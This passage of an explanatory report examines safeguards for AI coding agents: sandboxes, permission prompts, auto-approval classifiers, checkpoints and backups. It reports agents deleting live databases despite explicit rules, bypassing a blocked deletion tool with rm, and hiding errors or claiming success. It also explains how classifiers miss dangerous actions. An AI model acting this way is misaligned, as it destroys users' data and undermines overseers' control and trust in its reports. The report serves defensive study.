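Users can give up most of this protection with one setting. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in profiles for Codex, `:read-only`, `:workspace` and `:danger-full-access`, the last of which removes the local sandbox. Users can also allow more access than they intend. If they turn on network access for Codex commands without also turning on the separate proxy feature, the commands can reach the whole internet.

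### Which hazards each layer stops

The next table compares the layers for code that can write to one project folder and connect only to sites on an approved list. It assumes that process limits let the code read the rest of the computer, as in Claude Code and Codex. For the other layers, it assumes that the home directory is not mounted and that memory and processor use are limited.

"Contained" means the damage stays inside the boundary as long as the layer works. "Reduced" means some damage can still get out or affect the project.

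| Hazard | Process limits | Container | Container with gVisor | Small virtual machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting files outside the project | Contained | Contained | Contained | Contained |
| Contacting a site that is not on the list | Contained | Contained | Contained | Contained |
| Finding keys elsewhere on the computer | Untouched | Contained | Contained | Contained |
| Using up memory or processor time | Untouched | Contained | Contained | Contained |
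| Exposing a key supplied for the task | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Installing a harmful package under an invented name | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Package code that attacks the kernel | Reduced | Reduced | Contained | Contained |
| Deleting or spoiling files in the writable project | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Misusing a service that the task may use | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
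| Returning a wrong result without an error | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

The last three columns differ only where a package attacks the kernel. A user worried mainly about accidental deletion therefore gains less from moving from process limits to a virtual machine than from choosing carefully which folders to make writable. A company that runs code for many customers has more reason to pay for the stronger layers, because one customer's bad package could otherwise affect other customers.

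Isolation reduces the danger from a harmful package but doesn't eliminate it, because the package has the same access as the task. Inside a virtual machine, the package can't read SSH keys in the user's home directory on the host, but it can add code to the project. If the user later runs the project on the host, the added code runs there too.

The hazards in the last three rows, which isolation doesn't prevent, are also common in practice. A coding agent has to write to the project, so the kernel allows edits that break a function as well as edits that repair it. The $2,400 cloud bill came from requests the agent was allowed to make. The date function that misreads 132 days a year would give the same wrong answers in a virtual machine as on a laptop.

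It is difficult to estimate how many reported accidents isolation would have prevented, because Al Hasan and Biswas grouped incidents by the type of damage and not by where it happened. Besides the 170 incidents with data loss, they found system degradation in 411 and security breaches in 101, with some incidents in more than one group. A deleted home directory and a deleted source file both count as data loss, but only the first is outside the project.

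### How much access agents need

Isolation can remove the access that makes an agent useful. OpenAI considered Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, but Wiesen explains that Codex needs to work on the user's actual project with the user's own tools. AppContainer, another Windows mechanism, suited applications whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may run a shell, a package manager or any other program that the task turns out to require.

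Other developers had similar difficulties. Haugland reports that many commands need unexpected permissions, even for basic tests and builds. When Cursor first tested its sandbox, the agent often repeated a blocked command without asking for more access. Cursor reduced this problem by telling the model which restriction had caused the failure. Docker does not work in Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect even to an approved address because they don't use the proxy. Users can exclude such commands from the sandbox, but they then run with the user's full access.

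Some of the most useful work agents do needs powerful access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine there, and the company says it has made its developers more productive.

One argument for sandboxing is that most tasks need little access, and the best evidence for this is how often agents are interrupted. Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission prompts in its own tests. A sandboxed agent mostly stops when it needs something outside its limits, so these figures suggest that much of the work stays within them. But Cursor's sandboxed agents still stopped 60% as often as unsandboxed ones, usually to ask for internet access. Neither figure measures the share of tasks that agents finished without leaving the sandbox.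 Both companies also sell agents, so they benefit from showing that isolation is convenient.

Zed's developers say their default limits are "more than enough" for many interactions, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. OpenAI (2026) gives a more detailed example, describing how its own staff use Codex. The company makes the sandbox mandatory, allows connections to expected sites and requires approval before Codex contacts unfamiliar ones. OpenAI can evidently do a lot of software development under these rules.

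Even so, OpenAI relaxes the limits for everyday work. Common harmless commands, such as those that only inspect a group of servers, may run outside the sandbox. Its published sample settings also make the whole `~/development` folder writable. That is convenient for someone who works on several projects, but a faulty script in one project could delete all the others.

The reply is fairly convincing for editing and testing code. It is weaker for clearing caches, tidying desktops and managing live services, which require changes outside a project folder. Several of the worst accidents happened during such tasks. Agents could therefore do most of their work in a sandbox and still cause many of the serious accidents outside it.

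In the Bengaluru case, the user wanted to clear an application's cache. This task would have failed in a sandbox that let the agent write only to a project folder. The agent might then have asked to run the command outside the sandbox, where the misplaced quotation marks would have caused the same damage. The user could instead have kept the sandbox and added the cache folders to its writable paths, which Claude Code allows. The faulty command would still have tried to delete everything on the computer, but it could have deleted only files in the project and the caches.

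## Approval prompts, backups and undo

An agent inside a sandbox can still delete a project's files or misuse a service that the task needs. To guard against this, a person or a second model can check an action before it runs, and a backup of the data can make a bad action reversible.

### What the user sees before approving

When an agent proposes an action that its settings don't allow, the harness shows the user the command and waits for an answer. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that a user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

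The user sees the command but not its effects. Suppose an agent has written a script to clear out a test folder and asks to run it:

```
python clear_mirror.py
```

This line looks the same whether the script deletes ten temporary files or follows a link into live data, as happened when an agent deleted 48,218 files. The user could open the script first, but would have to work out what each path leads to on that computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which analyzes 290 public reports of agents misusing files, gives the example of `cargo build`, an ordinary command for compiling a program. If one of the program's packages is malicious, the same command can also read the user's SSH key, and the prompt doesn't show this.

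Developers who check code carefully don't always check actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more prompts, but the survey can't establish the reason. Its respondents came from social media, referrals and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

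### How often users approve

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Some rules allow every command that starts with `python`, which covers any Python script the agent writes. OpenAI found the same kind of rule among its own staff.

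Users who approve 97% of requests may still be reviewing them carefully. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

To measure how much attention people pay to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is good evidence of fatigue. But even early in a session, more than four-fifths of testers failed to refuse the command, so showing fewer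 prompts would not be enough.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake would not destroy their own files, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. However, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting a task. People read plans more critically than commands, possibly because plans describe the work in sentences or because they come up less often.

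### Classifiers that replace some prompts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor now offer a second model that decides whether an action may run. Claude Code's version is called auto mode. The agent can read files, and edit those within the project, without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the second model, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision. It reasons at more length only about actions that the first step would block. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

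Codex's version, Auto-review, covers less because it applies only to actions that would leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, and the agent found a safer route in four of the seven cases it denied. Three actions stopped for a person, instead of 720.

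The developers tested their own classifiers, and Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the target, the risk or the extent of the possible damage was not.

| Test | Dangerous actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, real sessions of Anthropic employees | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
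| Claude Code, the dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Claude Code, deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0%, or 70.3% where the classifier checked the action | 31.9% |
| Codex, invented cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

The 17% is based on about nine misses, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues attribute the much higher rate in their test to a different workload and do not claim that it contradicts Anthropic's result. They deliberately chose ambiguous prompts, so 81% is not an estimate for everyday work. Still, many of the accidents in earlier sections began with ambiguous requests, such as to clear a cache or organize a desktop.

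Part of the gap arises because the classifier does not check edits to project files, which auto mode allows by default. These edits made up more than a third of the actions in the independent test. When the usual command was not available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. Anthropic exempts these edits from the check because users can review them through version control, which assumes that the user has it.

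In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history.

If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents, which gives it an advantage over a person who reads only the prompt. But Anthropic withholds the output of earlier commands from the classifier to keep hostile text from influencing the decision. If a folder listing had revealed links to live data, the classifier would not have had that information. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the environment, such as whether a project has unsaved work when a command could discard that work.

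The classifier did far better than the testers on the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester approved, and the testers blocked only six that it allowed, so having both review every command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% still gets through. He also wants more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's claims about attacks.

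The benefit also depends on how people use auto mode. Anthropic promotes it for longer unattended work, so agents may well attempt more dangerous commands. At the rates in this experiment, they could attempt almost eight times as many before the classifier let through as many as the testers did. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

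Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that version 2.1.283 made it the default on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but its experiment suggests they will need more than the text of a command to review them well. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action, which would at least distinguish editing a file from deleting a database.

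### Why "do not delete" is only a request

A rule in the prompt is text that influences what the model writes next. The operating system and the database never receive that rule, so they carry out a forbidden command like any other. Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's data and could afterwards quote the project rules it had been given.

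The researchers found that the model did not follow an explicit instruction in 56 of the 290 reports of file misuse. In 38 the model ignored the instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the prompt during a long session, with some reports in both groups. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that was no longer in its prompt.

Written rules are still useful for telling the agent what the user wants, since most tasks involve preferences that no permission system can express, such as keeping a function's style. Claude Code's classifier also reads the user's messages, so both it and the agent see any ban stated there. But anyone who would be seriously harmed by a violation should enforce the rule with a technical limit, for example by giving the agent a database account that cannot delete tables.

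A harness rule that appears to prevent deletion may not do so. Some harnesses let users block the agent's own deletion tool, but in several reports the agent then deleted the files with `rm`. Adding a text filter that blocks `rm` is also not enough, since a script can call Python's `os.remove` instead.

### Checkpoints of edited files

In 40% of the file-misuse reports with a known outcome, nobody could fully reverse the damage. In another 29%, it took considerable work to repair, and in the remaining 31% it was easy to undo. How easily the damage could be undone often depended on which copies existed before the agent started.

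Claude Code makes a checkpoint before each user request, and the user can return the files to that point. The checkpoint records only changes made with the agent's file-editing tools, so it tends to include the code an agent writes but not the changes that code makes when it runs. If the agent uses its editing tool to write `total.py`, then runs the script and it overwrites `expenses.csv`, going back to the checkpoint removes the script but doesn't repair the expense file.

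Anthropic lists further gaps in Claude Code's checkpoints, which usually miss edits by subagents (agents that the first agent starts) and changes the user makes outside Claude Code. Restoring a checkpoint also skips linked files. Claude Code deletes a session's snapshots after about 30 days by default, and Anthropic advises users to keep using version control. Kiro, another coding agent, keeps checkpoints only for the current session and doesn't track files outside the working folder.

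A file system can record changes more completely, because every script has to go through it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, a Linux file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also reports which files each command changed. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and needed the user less.

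These are small tests by the system's own designers, and someone still has to review the changes at the end. But the reviewer sees a list of affected files, whereas an ordinary prompt shows the command without that list. YoloFS doesn't cover remote services, so it could not have held back PocketOS's request to Railway.

### Version control with a remote copy

Git can restore any committed version of a file, whether the agent changed the file through an editing tool or a script. If the history exists only in the project folder, a command that deletes the folder deletes the history too. Pushing the commits to a service such as GitHub puts a second copy on another machine. The developer who lost 48,218 files had no usable copy of this kind.

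A remote copy doesn't include uncommitted or unpushed work, and it usually leaves out databases, large data files and `.env` files too. An agent that can push to the remote copy may also be able to damage it. Anthropic's internal log of incidents includes one in which an agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction. GitHub and similar services can block force-pushes and deletions on chosen branches, and the project's owner should set this up with an account that the agent doesn't use.

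### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, a service marks data as deleted but keeps it for a set period so the user can restore it. The delay works whatever the reason for the deletion request, and it needs no special support in the agent's code.

The service has to apply the delay however a deletion is requested. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website but carried out the same request immediately if a program sent it through the API. A delay also protects less if the agent can end it early. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps items for 30 days unless a user empties it sooner. An agent with permission to empty the trash could make a mistaken deletion permanent.

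A deletion delay also helps only if someone notices the deletion before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a rarely used database on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before anyone returns to work. The delay usually covers only the deletion of a whole item, such as a storage volume. If a script sets every customer's balance to zero, the delay doesn't apply, because the volume itself hasn't been deleted.

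### Backups that the agent cannot delete

A backup can restore data after any of these accidents if the accident doesn't reach the backup. The accident at PocketOS reached its backups because they were on the same volume as its database. It is safer to keep backups in a second account and give the backup program a credential that can add new copies but not change or delete old ones. The agent should have no credential for that account.

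A backup restores only data that existed when it was made. If a company backs up its records every midnight and they are deleted at 6 p.m., it loses 18 hours of new records. The company also has to keep old backups long enough for someone to notice an error. If a date function starts writing the wrong month into the accounts in January and the company keeps backups for 30 days, every copy will contain the mistake by March.

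Restoring a backup cannot recall an email, cancel a payment or make a leaked key secret again. Teams should practise restoring from backups, because a backup job can run for months without producing a usable copy.

### What Railway and Replit changed

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after PocketOS lost its database, announced that volume deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays the deletion of backups too and plans to make each token's permissions clearer. Under the new rules, the agent's request would have started the 48-hour wait, and PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, could have cancelled the deletion instead of waiting two days for Railway to recover the data. The rental companies might still have lost access until he cancelled it.

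Abdelwahab writes that the same problem can't happen again, but that holds only if somebody acts within the 48 hours. He also says that Railway's built-in agent holds destructive operations for the user to review. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported that this agent had deleted a production database's volume while looking into a connection error. Nobody has confirmed the report, and the customer later marked it as solved.

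Replit's main change was to separate development databases from production ones automatically, which made live data harder to reach from a development task, whereas Railway made deletions easier to reverse. Neither change would help with a task that has to modify live data, such as correcting customer records, where the user needs a recent backup.

### Who should prevent the damage

After the PocketOS incident, many commenters blamed Crane. In sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, one customer replied that others should be fine as long as they did not leave a production key in a random file. The best argument for this view is that only users know which data they most need to keep. A backup elsewhere also protects them from fire, theft and human mistakes. The analysis of file misuse gives this some support, since its example of a total loss is personal data without a backup and its example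 of an easy recovery is restoring files with Git. Another customer in the thread added a second backup after the incident.

PocketOS had recent backups, but Railway had stored them where one request could delete everything. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane accused the industry of marketing AI safety faster than it delivers it. Jacobs reports that Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision. Crane objected that Railway accepted the deletion without confirmation, kept backups beside the live data and issued tokens with broad permissions, while encouraging customers to use coding agents.

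The strongest evidence for Crane is that Railway took its website's existing 48-hour delay and extended it to the API within a week, which shows that the protection was practical. His demand for a confirmation step is less convincing, because an agent's script could send the confirmation along with the request. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, goes further and describes such losses as failures of the tools, not of agents. He was writing on the blog of Prisma, whose database tool had emptied a developer's live database that month after an agent gave it the wrong address.

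Al Hasan and Biswas want more of the controls built into the coding agents' own software. They call for access limits that depend on the task, better ways to reverse changes, and agents that stop safely and report failure when they can't finish. Their best evidence is that agents in the 547 incidents often changed the system, hid errors or claimed success instead of stopping. The analysis of file misuse also found that weaknesses in the harness contributed to the misuse in 218 of 290 reports, while the model was a cause in 168. Neither study tested whether the proposed controls would have prevented the incidents. A harness also often can't identify which remote volume holds a company's live data.

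Crane has the better argument about remote deletions, because a service can delay every deletion, whichever agent or script requests it. Al Hasan and Biswas's proposals matter more on a user's own computer, where no service provider is involved. PocketOS would have needed a separate backup even with a flawless agent, since a tired employee with the same token could have sent the same request.
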